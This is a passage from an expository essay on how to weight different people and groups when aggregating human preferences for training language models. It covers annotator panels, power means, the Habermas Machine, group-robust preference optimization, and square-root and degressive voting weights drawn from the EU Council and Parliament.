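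The researchers had difficulty rebalancing each national sample to census proportions by age, ethnicity and gender, aiming for 300 people. The target for Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83 of a person, and no Asian women aged 45 to 54 took part. The American sample shrank from 297 eligible people to 230 and still had too many white participants. The gaps were wider outside the two census samples. All 6,584 African workers who met the recruitment criteria lived in South Africa, so no set of weights could make them represent Nigeria.

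To measure how the choice of annotators affects everyone else, the researchers had randomly drawn panels choose one model for the whole population. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from the full national sample. Others had 100 members drawn only from men, only from white people or only from people aged 45 or over. The researchers first averaged each person's ratings, so that people who gave more ratings did not count more, and each panel then chose the model with the highest average. The researchers measured how well the chosen model suited the whole sample and, separately, its non-male, non-white and under-45 members. Their two measures of welfare were the average rating and how often people picked the model as their favourite when its answer was among those shown.

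Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that served the population badly. Panels of American men did worse for the American sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. White panels seemed to do slightly better than representative ones for the whole sample, but worse for non-white people. A developer who tracked only the overall average would have judged the all-white panel better. When Americans compared models side by side, no model was the favourite of more than 45 per cent of them, so any single choice left most people preferring something else. The British results were similar.

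The researchers acknowledge several limits. The panels chose among existing models, and nobody trained a new model on each panel's feedback. Because participants wrote their own prompts, differences between panels could reflect different topics of conversation rather than different tastes. Some differences may also be chance, because the groups were small. The finding about panel size is the firmest, because it follows from ordinary sampling error. In a related analysis of the dataset, ten participants supplied about one comparison for each pair of models, compared with about 14 for 100 participants.

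### Combining predicted rewards

Some systems estimate a reward for each person and then combine the rewards directly. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which introduced the consensus-statement system described earlier, used the equal-weight power mean over individuals, with an inequality parameter equal to $1 - p$. The individuals were British participants in small groups, usually of four or five, who wrote opinions on policy questions.

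Compared with the same model without the selection step, choosing drafts by predicted average agreement raised the agreement of both the average member and the least satisfied member. On about 41 per cent of questions that initially divided the group, at least one draft won everyone's support. To check that individual opinions mattered, the researchers had the system leave out some members' opinions without telling them. Those members rated their agreement with the resulting draft 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than members whose opinions were used, though quality ratings hardly differed.

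Changing the exponent had no such clear effect. A separate test chose drafts by the average, the geometric mean or the minimum of the predicted rewards, and no rule reliably scored best on the measure it maximised. The only statistically significant difference was that drafts chosen for the best average also had a better minimum than drafts chosen for the best minimum. The researchers suggest that maximising the average already helps dissenters in this task. Alternatively, the lowest of five predictions may be a noisier guide than their average. Either way, the test covers only groups of at most five and similar drafts, so it gives little reason to expect the exponent to matter as little in a large population with opposed interests.

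### Combining rankings

The successor to this system, the Habermas Machine, represents each person's preferences as a ranking instead of a score. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 British participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Group members wrote their opinions privately, a language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election, members criticised the winning statement, and the process ran again with their criticisms included.

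The election uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and resolves cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay on the system, defends rankings on the grounds that they don't require a common scale for different people's preferences and may reward people less for exaggerating how strongly they feel.

Rankings come closer to one person, one vote, but they don't record how strongly people prefer one statement to another. Suppose three members of a group value statements J, K and L at 10, 9 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 8 and 10. J wins every head-to-head contest by three votes to two, so it wins the election, and two people get a reward of 0. K would have given an average reward of 8.6, compared with 6 for J. The election therefore gives a minority no special protection. Any protection has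 to come from the drafting stage, for instance if the language model writes statements that both sides can accept.

Tessler and colleagues tested how minorities fared by comparing texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that let software measure how similar passages are in meaning. According to the essay, the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, as counting each person equally would suggest. After members criticised these statements, the revised versions gave minority views more than their proportional share.

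This is encouraging for minorities, but it measures what the statements contained, not how well they served dissenters. Support for the majority position rose after deliberation, and the text comparison can't show whether the minority was persuaded or just gave in. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of trained human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges rated the system's statements better at capturing the majority's view but saw no significant difference in whether they included the minority's.

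### Learning from a few comparisons per person

When there are too few comparisons per person, developers can group people, or they can share information across people while keeping each person's reward distinct. The 2022 consensus system takes the second approach, using one reward model that reads a person's written opinion along with the draft. The model was trained on about 10,400 pairs of ratings from about 1,500 people, or roughly seven pairs each, which is far too few to fit a separate model for each person.

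Zhong and colleagues share information across parties by assuming that each party's reward function is a mixture of a few common taste profiles. Suppose responses have 1,000 measurable features and there are 200 people. Separate reward functions require 200,000 numbers. If everyone's tastes are mixtures of five profiles, 5,000 numbers describe the profiles and 1,000 describe the mixtures. They prove bounds on the resulting errors, provided that the assumption holds and the parties' tastes vary enough to reveal the profiles.

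This assumption disadvantages people with unusual tastes. If no mixture of the profiles fits someone well, the model replaces that person's preferences with the nearest ones it can represent, and the weight of $1/n$ goes to an inaccurate picture of them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* raises a similar concern about language models, which may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. Quality checks can also remove people altogether. In the 2022 system, participants rated every draft twice, and the reward model's training data excluded those whose two sets of ratings agreed too little.

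### When one person decides the outcome

Errors in individual rewards matter most when the power mean is close to max-min. Suppose one policy gives 99 people a reward of 10 and one person a reward of 1, while another gives all 100 people 3. The first policy has an average of 9.91 and a geometric mean of 9.77. At $p = -5$, the lowest exponent in Ding and colleagues' main comparison, its power mean is only 2.51. The second policy therefore scores higher, even though choosing it lowers 99 people's rewards from 10 to 3 to raise one person's from 1 to 3.

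Some defenders of max-min accept this result when the worst-off person really is at 1 and the loss is serious. The result is much harder to accept when the 1 is a measurement error. Suppose all 100 people have a true reward of 5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will then average about 2.5. With 1,000 people it will average about 1.8, because a larger group is more likely to include a very low estimate.

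The cautious optimisation that Zhong and colleagues use can make this worse under max-min. Someone who made few comparisons has a wide range of plausible rewards, and so a very low worst case. The person the developer knows least about may therefore be counted as the worst-off and determine the policy. A moderate exponent limits this risk. At $p = -1$, the first policy in the example has a power mean of 9.17 and still beats the second, although the one person left at 1 lowers the mean more than they would at $p = 1$.

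## Counting every group equally

Counting each person once gives a group weight in proportion to its size, so a group of 10 people out of 100 has a tenth of the weight on every question. Group-equal weights instead give each of $g$ groups a weight of $1/g$, however many members it has.

### Minorities that always lose

People accept losing a vote more readily when they can expect to win another one. Someone in the minority on taxes may be in the majority on transport. A permanent minority keeps losing because the same larger group opposes it every time.

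Suppose a chatbot faces 100 contested questions, and 90 people always want one answer while 10 always want the other. Getting the preferred answer is always worth 1 point to each member of the large group. It is worth 3 points to each member of the small group on 20 of the questions and half a point on the other 80. If the developer weights people equally at $p = 1$, the large group wins all 100 questions, because 90 × 1 exceeds even 10 × 3. If the developer weights the groups equally, the small group wins the 20 questions that matter most to it and the large group wins the rest.

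A lower exponent can also help the small group, but only if its members are badly off overall. If everyone also gets 200 points from questions nobody disputes, and the developer weights people equally, the large group still wins all 100 contested questions at $p = 0$ and at $p = -1$. Group weights protect a minority that is well off overall but loses every contested question.

### Claims that belong to a community

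The philosopher Will Kymlicka gave the best-known liberal defence of group rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that individual freedom depends on a secure culture, because people choose how to live from the options that their culture makes available and meaningful. Members of the majority already have this security, because schools, courts and public holidays follow their language and customs. A national minority, such as an Indigenous people, can lose it when the majority outvotes or outbids its members on language policy or land. Kymlicka argues that group rights, such as self-government or guaranteed representation, correct this disadvantage and are compatible with treating individuals as equals.

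Suppose users ask a chatbot to describe a ceremony that a community of 5,000 people keeps private. Millions of users would each gain a little from an answer. Adding up individual rewards treats the community's objection as 5,000 preferences among millions, but the community is claiming the authority to decide. Weighting groups equally comes closer to recognising that claim, although the other groups can still outweigh the community. A firm right to refuse would be a constraint on the policy, not a weight.

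Kymlicka's argument applies to groups that sustain a way of life, so it doesn't support equal weights for age brackets or for annotators who like long answers. It also shows that some groups deserve protection, but not that each deserves a weight of exactly $1/g$.

### What equal group weights do per person

If a group has $n_g$ members and its entry is their average reward, each member's share of the total weight at $p = 1$ is

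$$\frac{1}{g} \times \frac{1}{n_g} = \frac{1}{g\,n_g}$$

Compared with counting every person equally, counting every group equally multiplies a person's weight by the average group size divided by the size of their own group. In the running example, the average group has 33.3 members.

| Type | People | Weight per person, people equal | Weight per person, groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 0.0100 | 0.0056 |
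| b | 30 | 0.0100 | 0.0111 |
| c | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |

Each person of type c now counts six times as much as each person of type a. The average of the three group means is 4.67 for X and 5 for Y, so Y wins, although X wins by 6.2 to 5.7 when people count equally.

The United States Senate weights all 50 states equally by giving each two senators. At the 2020 census California had about 39.5 million residents and Wyoming about 577,000, so a Wyoming resident has nearly 69 times the weight of a Californian. In the United Nations General Assembly every member state has one vote, which gives a citizen of Tuvalu more than 100,000 times the weight of a citizen of India.

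The ratio of 41 that the Supreme Court rejected in Alabama was smaller than either. Alabama cited the US Senate as a precedent, but the Court answered that the states were sovereign when they formed the union, whereas counties are subdivisions that a state creates for its own convenience. By that reasoning, groups should get equal weight if they have a standing of their own. A tribal nation does, but an age bracket that a developer chose for an annotation survey looks more like a county.

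The US Senate and the UN General Assembly give each state equal votes, but both have limited power. The Senate shares power with a House of Representatives whose seats are allocated by population, and most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. A developer who optimises a single group-equal objective has no similar limit on the effect of equal weighting.

### When nobody knows the mix of users

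Developers can have a reason to avoid size-proportional weights even if they don't believe in group rights, because they may not know how large each group will be among the system's eventual users. Let $m_g(\pi)$ be group $g$'s mean reward under policy $\pi$, and let $\lambda_g$ be its share of future users. The average reward per user is then $\sum_g \lambda_g m_g(\pi)$. A weighted average can't fall below its smallest entry, and it falls exactly that far when all the users belong to the worst-off group. So

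$$\min_{\lambda}\ \sum_g \lambda_g\, m_g(\pi) = \min_g\ m_g(\pi)$$

where the minimum on the left runs over every possible mixture of the groups. The max-min policy over groups therefore has the best guaranteed average, whoever turns up. In the running example, X guarantees 2 and Y guarantees 3. With type c fixed at 10 per cent, X has the higher average only if type a makes up more than 47.5 per cent of users, so a developer who trained on a 60 per cent share could easily pick the wrong policy.

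The same uncertainty can also justify equal weights at $p = 1$. If a developer has no reason to expect one group to be larger than another, each group's expected share is $1/g$, and the expected average reward is the equal-weight average of the group means.

Both arguments assume that only the mix of users changes, and that future members of each group want what its annotators wanted. They also weaken quickly as the developer learns more about the mix. Suppose the developer is confident that type a will make up 50 to 70 per cent of users and type c 5 to 15 per cent. The worst average in that range is 5.7 for X and 5.55 for Y, so X is the safer choice. Max-min is the cautious policy only if the developer can't rule out a population made up almost entirely of the worst-served group.

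### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, brought this argument to federated learning. They point out that weighting clients by their amount of data assumes that future use will match the mix of data collected. In their example, most of the training data comes from expensive phones, and 70 per cent of the people using those phones are technical users such as software engineers, compared with 5 per cent of the wider public. They therefore choose the model whose loss is lowest under the least favourable mixture of clients, and let the developer exclude implausible mixtures. More recent work, such as *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026), also treats the true mixture as unknown and possibly different from the proportions in the sample.

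Mohri and colleagues use a small example to prove that more data doesn't solve the problem. Every item from one source has the label 1, while items from the other source have the label 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model trained on equal amounts of both gives label 1 a probability of ¾, and its loss is 0.29 on the predictable source and 0.84 on the random one. The model with the lowest worst-case loss gives each label a probability of ½ and has a loss of 0.69 on both sources. More data doesn't close the gap between 0.84 and 0.69.

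The example also shows a weakness of the method. The robust model raises the average loss from 0.56 to 0.69 and does not use the only pattern in the data. No model can get the random source's loss below 0.69, so this source alone determines the solution. In preference data, a group whose members disagree looks much like a random source. A worst-case loss can therefore direct training towards the group that is hardest to predict, which may not be the group the system serves worst.

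### From worst-case loss to preference training

A large neural network can fit its training data perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero, even the worst group's. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that minimising the worst group's training loss then fails, because the remaining errors appear only on new data. The method worked when they also kept the network from fitting the training data so closely, by penalising large parameters more strongly or ending training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. Language models can also memorise training comparisons, so equal treatment of groups during training is weak evidence of equal treatment afterwards.

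Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-group objective to human preferences. They build on direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make chosen responses more likely than rejected ones. Their algorithm multiplies a group's weight by a number that grows with the group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and uses them to update the language model. For example, if two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size is 1, the group with the higher loss will hold 60 per cent of the weight after one round and 88 per cent after five.

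Simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons also included a method that divides each comparison's loss by the size of its group, which gives every group the same fixed weight. When the groups differed only in size, fixed weights did nearly as well as the adaptive ones. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, the adaptive weights reduced the worst group's loss, while the fixed weights changed nothing because they correct only for unequal amounts of data.

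Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 data points per country. Over five training runs, the adaptive method had a lower worst-country loss and a smaller gap between countries than the standard method. The two worst-served countries had already done badly before preference training, and the researchers attribute their poor results to the original model. They add that max-min may be too conservative and lower average performance, and that their method helps little when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

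This experiment only partly involves compromise between groups, because Ramesh and colleagues add the group to the prompt. The model can therefore learn to answer Nigerians one way and Japanese people another, and the weights determine how much of the training effort each country gets. Training a public chatbot that must give everyone the same answer is harder, since a gain for one group can be a loss for another.

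### Multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues study the harder problem in work that they first circulated in March 2024 and have since revised. They combine the parties' separate rewards with equal weights, under a utilitarian objective ($p = 1$), a Nash objective ($p = 0$) or an egalitarian one (max-min). With types a, b and c as the parties, the running example gives these values:

| Objective | X, groups equal | Y, groups equal | X, people equal | Y, people equal |
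|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4.67 | 5 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Nash | 4 | 4.76 | 5.66 | 5.60 |
| Egalitarian | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Y wins on all three objectives when groups count equally. When people count equally, X wins on the first two, but Y still wins in the egalitarian row because max-min doesn't use the weights.

The Nash objective is useful when a developer can't tell whether 4 points means the same to two communities, because it doesn't need a common scale. If one community's rewards all double, every policy's Nash welfare rises by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The choice of zero still matters.

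Giving every party equal weight does little for a minority if one reward model has to represent everybody. Zhong and colleagues also simulated 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Half the parties in each cluster supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. One baseline fitted a single reward model that counted every comparison equally, and another fitted a single model that gave every party the same total weight. Both stayed well short of the best possible Nash welfare, even when every party supplied at least 3,000 comparisons. The method with separate rewards came closer at every sample size.

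The policy that Zhong and colleagues trained for Nash welfare also beat the pooled policy on the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. All of this evidence comes from small simulated problems with nine possible responses, not from a trained chatbot. The theory also takes the parties and their weights as given, so its guarantees hold equally for a list of three parties and a list of thirty, and it can't help a developer choose between them.

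### Who draws up the list

That choice can decide the outcome. In the running example, suppose the developer puts types b and c into one group of 40 people, with a mean reward of 3.5 under X and 5.25 under Y. The equal-weight average over the two groups is 5.75 for X and 5.63 for Y, so X now wins, although nobody's reward has changed. People who want more influence also have a reason to get extra groups onto the list.

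Defenders of group-equal weights can reply that a good list of groups comes from outside the decision. The UN admits a new member only after a recommendation from the Security Council and a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly. The US Constitution forbids Congress to carve a new state out of an existing one without that state's consent. A developer could likewise adopt categories from a census or a treaty, or let an algorithm find groups, as MaxMin-RLHF and the opinion-mapping platform Polis do. An outside list is harder to manipulate, but the people who drew it up had other purposes, so its categories may not match the disagreements that matter for a chatbot. The Senate, for example, has no members from Washington, DC, which has more residents than Wyoming.

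Max-min partly avoids this problem. Any mixture of merged groups is also a mixture of the original ones, so the guarantee from a finer list always covers more populations. With b and c merged, Y appears to guarantee 5.25, but a population made up entirely of type c would get only 3. If the developer wants protection against unknown mixtures, splitting groups is therefore safe in principle, though the amount of data limits how finely they can be split.

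### Disagreement inside a group

If a group's entry is the mean of its members' rewards, a dissenter in a small group gets the same enlarged weight as every other member, but if the entry is the majority's view, the dissenter's weight goes to the majority. Ramesh and colleagues used the second method in their survey experiment. They made each country's most popular answer the preferred response and a random alternative the rejected one, so a country that split 51 to 49 would have been treated as unanimous.

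Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the wider society, from internal restrictions, which let a group limit its own members' freedom. He supports the first and generally rejects the second. Extra weight for a community is an external protection as long as each member has a say in what the community's entry contains. It works more like an internal restriction if community leaders supply the comparisons and the chatbot then gives the leaders' answers to members who disagree.

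Defenders of group weights can fairly point out that weighting people equally doesn't remove this problem, because a developer with few comparisons per person often has to estimate each person's rewards from group data.

### Small groups and poor estimates

Equal weights on groups put the most weight per person where the developer has the least data. If rewards vary by the same amount within each type, the average of the three group means in the running example is about as precise as an equal-person average over 60 people, although 100 took part. Max-min relies even more on the smallest group. When every mixture is possible, Mohri and colleagues' bound on the model's error contains a term that shrinks only as the smallest group's sample grows, so more data from other groups doesn't reduce it. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that a phone typically holds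 only a few hundred examples, so it treats collections of phones as the units, for statistical reasons rather than fairness.

The simplest remedy is to recruit more annotators from small groups, since a group's share of the data doesn't have to match its weight. Where recruits are scarce, the developer can use other groups' comparisons to help estimate a small group's reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) do this in *SharedRep-RLHF*. Much like Zhong and colleagues, they treat each group's reward as a mixture of a few traits, which they estimate from every group's comparisons. They then train the policy for whichever group has the lowest reward.

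They compared this with MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model for each group, on two tasks with simulated annotators. In one, a small language model continued film reviews. The majority wanted short text, and the minority's score was 70 per cent positive sentiment and 30 per cent brevity. In the other, a model solved school maths problems. A correct answer made up 20 per cent of each group's score, and the rest was brevity for the majority and step-by-step Socratic explanation for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score, where higher is better.

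| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, and the minority scored noticeably lower under both methods. On reviews, sharing traits helped at every minority share, and it helped most when the minority was smallest. The maths results are less consistent. Sharing traits more than doubled the minority's score at 5 per cent, but separate models did better at 15 and 20 per cent. A shortage of data can't explain why separate models also did better with a 1 per cent minority than with a 5 per cent one. Differences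 between training runs may account for some of the maths results.

The researchers also built overlap between the groups into both tasks, with brevity as the shared trait in the reviews and correct answers in the maths. Their method reduces to separate models when groups share no traits. Under Kymlicka's argument, a community whose preferences are unlike everyone else's has the strongest claim to its own weight, but it would probably gain the least from other people's data.

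## Square-root and degressively proportional weights

Weighting every person equally and weighting every group equally are the two ends of a scale. A developer can choose any point between them by making a group's weight proportional to its size $n_g$ raised to a power $\beta$:

$$w_g = \frac{n_g^{\,\beta}}{\sum_h n_h^{\,\beta}}$$

The weights are size-proportional at $\beta = 1$, group-equal at $\beta = 0$, and proportional to the square root of group size at $\beta = ½$. The table shows all three for the running example, with an ordinary average ($p = 1$) across the groups.

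| $\beta$ | Weight of a (60 people) | Weight of b (30) | Weight of c (10) | One c member relative to one a member | Average under X | Average under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| ½ | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% | 2.4 | 5.50 | 5.42 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6 | 4.67 | 5 |

X still wins narrowly with square-root weights ($\beta = 0.5$), but Y overtakes it when $\beta$ falls below about 0.40. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, a larger group gets more weight in total but less per member, which is what degressive proportionality means. Any such $\beta$ also gives a group a reason to split, since its two halves together get more weight than the whole.

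### Penrose's square-root law

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, gave an argument for square-root weights in 1946. He considered an assembly in which each group sends one delegate, who casts a single vote and follows the majority of the group. He assumed that each of a group's $n$ members is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal and decides independently.

Score each vote for the proposal as +1 and each vote against as −1, and let $S$ be the sum. The size of $S$, ignoring its sign, is the majority's margin. Each vote has mean 0 and variance 1, and the variances of independent votes add up, so $S$ has variance $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$. In a large group $S$ is approximately normal, and the average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Therefore

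$$\mathbb{E}\,|S| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

In a group of 100, the average margin is about 8 votes, or 54 to 46. In a group of 10,000, it is about 80 votes, or 5,040 to 4,960. Although the second group is 100 times as large, its delegate represents a net majority only 10 times as large.

Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, shows why the weight should equal this margin. He wants the weighted tally of delegates to come as close as possible to the tally of a popular vote. If $\xi$ is the delegate's vote, +1 or −1, then $\xi S = |S|$, and the expected squared gap for one group is

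$$\mathbb{E}\,(S - w\,\xi)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,S^2 - 2w\,\mathbb{E}\,|S| + w^2$$

This is smallest at $w = \mathbb{E}\,|S|$. Kirsch assumes that voters in different groups are independent, so the problem can be solved one group at a time. With the populations he gives, 82 million for Germany and 400,000 for Malta, Germany would get about 14 times Malta's weight rather than 205 times.

Penrose's argument starts from each citizen's influence on the outcome, and *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* retraces it. In a group of $n$ people, a member changes the delegate's vote only if everyone else is tied, which happens with a probability of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. That is 8 per cent in a group of 100 and 0.8 per cent in a group of 10,000. If a delegate's power in the assembly is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, the two effects cancel and every citizen has the same chance of changing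 the outcome.

### How much members agree

Both derivations depend on members deciding independently. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, drop that assumption and look for the voting rule that gives citizens the highest total expected benefit. If citizens' preferences are independent across countries and everyone cares equally about the result, a delegate's best weight is the expected surplus of citizens who agree with the delegate's vote over those who disagree. A country that splits 62 to 38 has a surplus of 24 per cent of its population.

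Their smallest example has three countries with one, one and three citizens, whose opinions are all independent. With proportional weights, the large country decides everything. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which are equivalent to one vote per country because any two countries can outvote the third. Under these weights, a minority of the five citizens gets its way in 2 of the 32 possible patterns of opinion, compared with 6 under proportional weights.

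To model agreement within a country, Barberà and Jackson divide its population into equal blocks, such as farmers or union members. Everyone in a block agrees, and blocks are independent of each other. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights approach the square root of population as the number of blocks grows. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and the best weights are proportional to population. In the running example, the first version with blocks of 10 people gives types a, b and c about 43, 34 and 23 per cent of the weight, and the second gives them 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

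Kirsch reaches a similar result by giving each group a shared leaning that varies from one proposal to the next. Suppose each member is 55 per cent likely to favour the side the group leans towards, and the group is equally likely to lean either way. A group of 10,000 then has an average margin of about 1,000 votes, compared with 80 if there were no shared leaning, and a group of a million has a margin of about 100,000. So even a weak shared leaning makes proportional weights best for large groups. If the leaning fades as groups get larger, the best weight can follow any power of population between ½ and 1, depending on how fast it fades. In this setting $\beta$ could be estimated from voting data. Kirsch cites statistical work on real elections by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) that casts doubt on the assumption that members vote independently.

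### Votes in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union resembles Penrose's assembly, because each government casts its votes as a block. Under the Treaty of Nice, which came into force in 2003, Germany had 29 votes and Malta had 3. Barberà and Jackson found that the best weights under fixed blocks of a million people explained 96 per cent of the variation in the Nice weights, while weights proportional to population explained 81 per cent. They treat the choice between the two as an empirical question and suspect that the truth lies between them, since small countries probably have fewer blocks than large ones, though perhaps not in proportion to their size.

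Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, proposed square-root weights for the Council. Their plan is known as the Jagiellonian compromise, after their university in Kraków. It also sets a quota, the share of the total weight needed to pass a proposal, at 62 per cent. The quota matters because a country's voting power is not always proportional to its weight. In Barberà and Jackson's model, a country of five blocks facing two countries of one block each gets a weight of 1.875, and any two countries can still outvote the third. If the large country has seven blocks, its weight is 2.19 and it wins every vote alone. Życzkowski and Słomczyński chose the quota that brings each country's voting power as close as possible to its weight. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, considers the quota a matter for politicians informed by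 theory.

Poland campaigned for square-root weights in 2007, but EU leaders kept a different rule, the double majority, which the Council has used since 2014. Most proposals need the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. According to *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011), the square-root plan would have given the largest states more power than the Treaty of Nice did, but less than the double majority does.

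The double majority requires a proposal to satisfy both people and states, rather than averaging their claims. If types a, b and c were member states, two of the three states but only 40 per cent of the people would support a switch from X to Y. A switch from Y to X would have the support of 60 per cent of the people but only one state. Both proposals would fail, so the existing policy would stay. That bias towards the status quo may suit a union of states that can carry on under existing law. It is harder to justify for a chatbot, where the status quo is whatever the starting model happens to do.

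### Seats in the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament from the same country can vote differently from each other. The EU treaties require degressive proportionality in the Parliament, with between 6 and 96 seats per country. A 2007 resolution of the Parliament defined this to mean that a member from a larger country must represent more citizens than a member from a smaller one, and that no country may have more seats than a more populous one. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6, so a German member represents roughly 870,000 people and a Maltese member fewer than 100,000.

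These conditions allow many different allocations. In 2011 a group of academics that included Grimmett met in Cambridge at the Parliament's request and proposed a formula, now called the Cambridge compromise. It would give each country 5 seats plus a number proportional to its population, rounded up and capped at 96. The allocation for the 2024 elections came from political negotiation instead.

The Cambridge formula is degressive because it adds a fixed share to a proportional one, rather than using a power of population. This makes it easy to see how much of a country's representation comes from being a country and how much from its population. If 100 points were divided among types a, b and c, with 5 reserved for each and the other 85 split in proportion to population, the weights would be 56, 30.5 and 13.5.

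### Diminishing value of winning

Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Apportionment*, defend degressive weights without assuming that citizens decide independently. They measure how well a voting rule serves a citizen by how often its decisions match what the citizen wants. They assume that each extra match is worth less to someone who already gets many, as an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person, and they add up the benefits over all citizens.

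Suppose one country has 60 people, four others have 10 each, and opinions in different countries are independent. With proportional weights, the large country always wins, and each small country wins half the time, when it agrees with the large one. If the large country's weight is cut from 6 times a small country's to 3 times, it loses only when all four small countries oppose it, which happens in one vote out of 16 on average. Its citizens' success rate falls from 100 to 93.75 per cent, and everyone else's rises from 50 to 56.25 per cent. Across all 100 people, the average success rate drops from 80 to 78.75 per cent, but the geometric mean rises from 0.758 to 0.764.

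Koriyama and colleagues prove that the best weight for a country is its population multiplied by the value its citizens would get from succeeding slightly more often. In their model, citizens of larger countries succeed at least as often as citizens of smaller ones, so that value is no higher for them and weight per person never rises with population. The best weights are proportional to population if every success is worth the same, and equal across countries if only the worst-off citizen matters. The result holds whether a country's delegation votes as a block or splits in proportion to its citizens' opinions.

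The case for degressive weights requires independence between countries. If some countries always vote together, they behave like one large country, and the best weights for them need not be degressive.

### From delegates to average rewards

Penrose's argument doesn't carry over unchanged to reward aggregation, because a group's entry there is usually its members' mean reward, not a yes or a no. If each group in Kirsch's calculation reports its mean, $S/n$, instead of its majority's choice, the squared gap between $S$ and $w \times S/n$ is $(1 - w/n)^2 S^2$. This is zero at $w = n$ however much the members agree, so size-proportional weights reproduce the popular tally exactly. Square-root weights make up for information lost when a delegate reports only which side won, and a mean keeps that information.

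Some training methods reduce a group to its majority, as Ramesh and colleagues did in their survey experiment. Barberà and Jackson's surplus is 2 per cent of the population in a country that splits 51 to 49 and 80 per cent in one that splits 90 to 10, but the majority label is the same in both. A developer who has the survey data can use these figures directly instead of guessing them from population size.

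Square-root weights would also be wrong for many of the groups that developers use. When an algorithm groups annotators by similarity of preferences, each group is close to a single block, so the best weights are proportional to size even if each group casts only one vote.

### Other reasons for degressive weights

The argument from diminishing value carries over, but a power mean may already include it. If a developer weights people equally and sets $p = 0$, a small increase in a group's reward raises the power mean in proportion to the group's size divided by its current reward. Under policy X, these ratios for the three types are 60/8, 30/4 and 10/2, or 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent of the total. These are degressive weights, even though the developer weighted people equally. Adding square-root weights would count the same concern twice.

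The exponent also targets low rewards better than a fixed rule about size does. If type a had a reward of 2 and type c a reward of 8, the 60 people of type a would have 77 per cent of the pull, more than their share of the population. Square-root weights would reduce their weight just because there are many of them.

Uncertainty about the mix of future users can justify equal weights, but it supports degressive weights when the developer has partial information. Suppose the developer is 75 per cent confident that the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and otherwise has no idea which groups will be larger. The expected shares are then 53.3, 30.8 and 15.8 per cent. Using them as weights at $p = 1$ gives each group a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its size, as the Cambridge formula does without its cap and rounding.

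Degressive weights can also make sense when annotators provide evidence about a fact, because a bias shared within a group limits how much extra members add. If the variance of the shared bias is a tenth of the variance of one person's random error, the most precise estimate gives groups of 60, 30 and 10 annotators weights of 40.7, 35.6 and 23.7 per cent. These sizes are numbers of annotators, so the calculation gives no reason to weight small communities more on questions of value.

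The remaining reason is political. Someone who thinks that people and communities both have claims to equal treatment may accept a compromise between those claims, as the EU's members did. That supports some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, but it doesn't favor ½ over 0.35, and in the running example those two values lead to different policies.

### A test of weights for predicting opinions

Group weights can also affect how accurately a model predicts a population's views. In *Demographic Pluralism* (September 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues at Amazon compared three weighting rules in a system that uses a language model to predict how people in a given country would answer a survey question. The system divides the population by age and gender, and by education, religion or ethnicity when the model judges these relevant. The model then writes several opinions for each group and turns each into a predicted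 distribution of answers. The system averages these predictions within each group with equal weights, then combines the groups.

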